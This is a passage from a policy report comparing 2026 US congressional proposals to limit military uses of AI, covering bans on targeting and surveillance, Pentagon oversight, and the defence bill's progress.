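| Senate defence bill | Congress, with bans on the same three kinds of use as Slotkin's bill | Nobody, under the three bans | The Pentagon's test office; a Pentagon record of failures and near misses |
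| House defence bill | The Pentagon, by updating its directive on subjects Congress lists | The bill orders a new policy and does not ban the three uses | The Pentagon, partly through a programme for reporting AI incidents |
| Bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 | The Secretary, through reporting rules and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors | Contractors may ignore the voluntary guidance | Contractors report under rules the Secretary writes |

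The Senate defence bill has the firmest bans because it drops Slotkin's waiver. It also requires that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The Arms Control Association considers its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. Gillibrand's bill would also have banned AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that out. She had no co-sponsors when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

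In most of these proposals, the Pentagon both uses the AI and does most of the checking. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the October bill as a way for the department to monitor the commercial models it already uses. That might reveal problems with vendors' products, but it would do less to uncover misuse by the Pentagon itself. An independent inspector with access to classified systems would address that weakness more directly than another reporting rule.

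The proposals also focus on weapons and the final decision to attack. According to Just Security, most AI tools that help people find and select targets fall outside the bans, although some of the testing and training rules would apply to them.

Slotkin's bill would not protect a vendor that refuses a lawful use either. When Coons and Reed launched their bill, the Office of Senator Coons (2026) criticised threats against companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts". The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow lawful uses, so even that principle would not settle the dispute.

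The annual defence bill is the best chance to turn some of these limits into law, but passing it has been unusually difficult. The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include robust limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

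By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the final package might appear within days. Three days later, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still pressing the Senate to pass the chip controls. It was not yet clear whether the negotiators had kept the Senate's limits on military AI, accepted the House's weaker provisions or dropped both.
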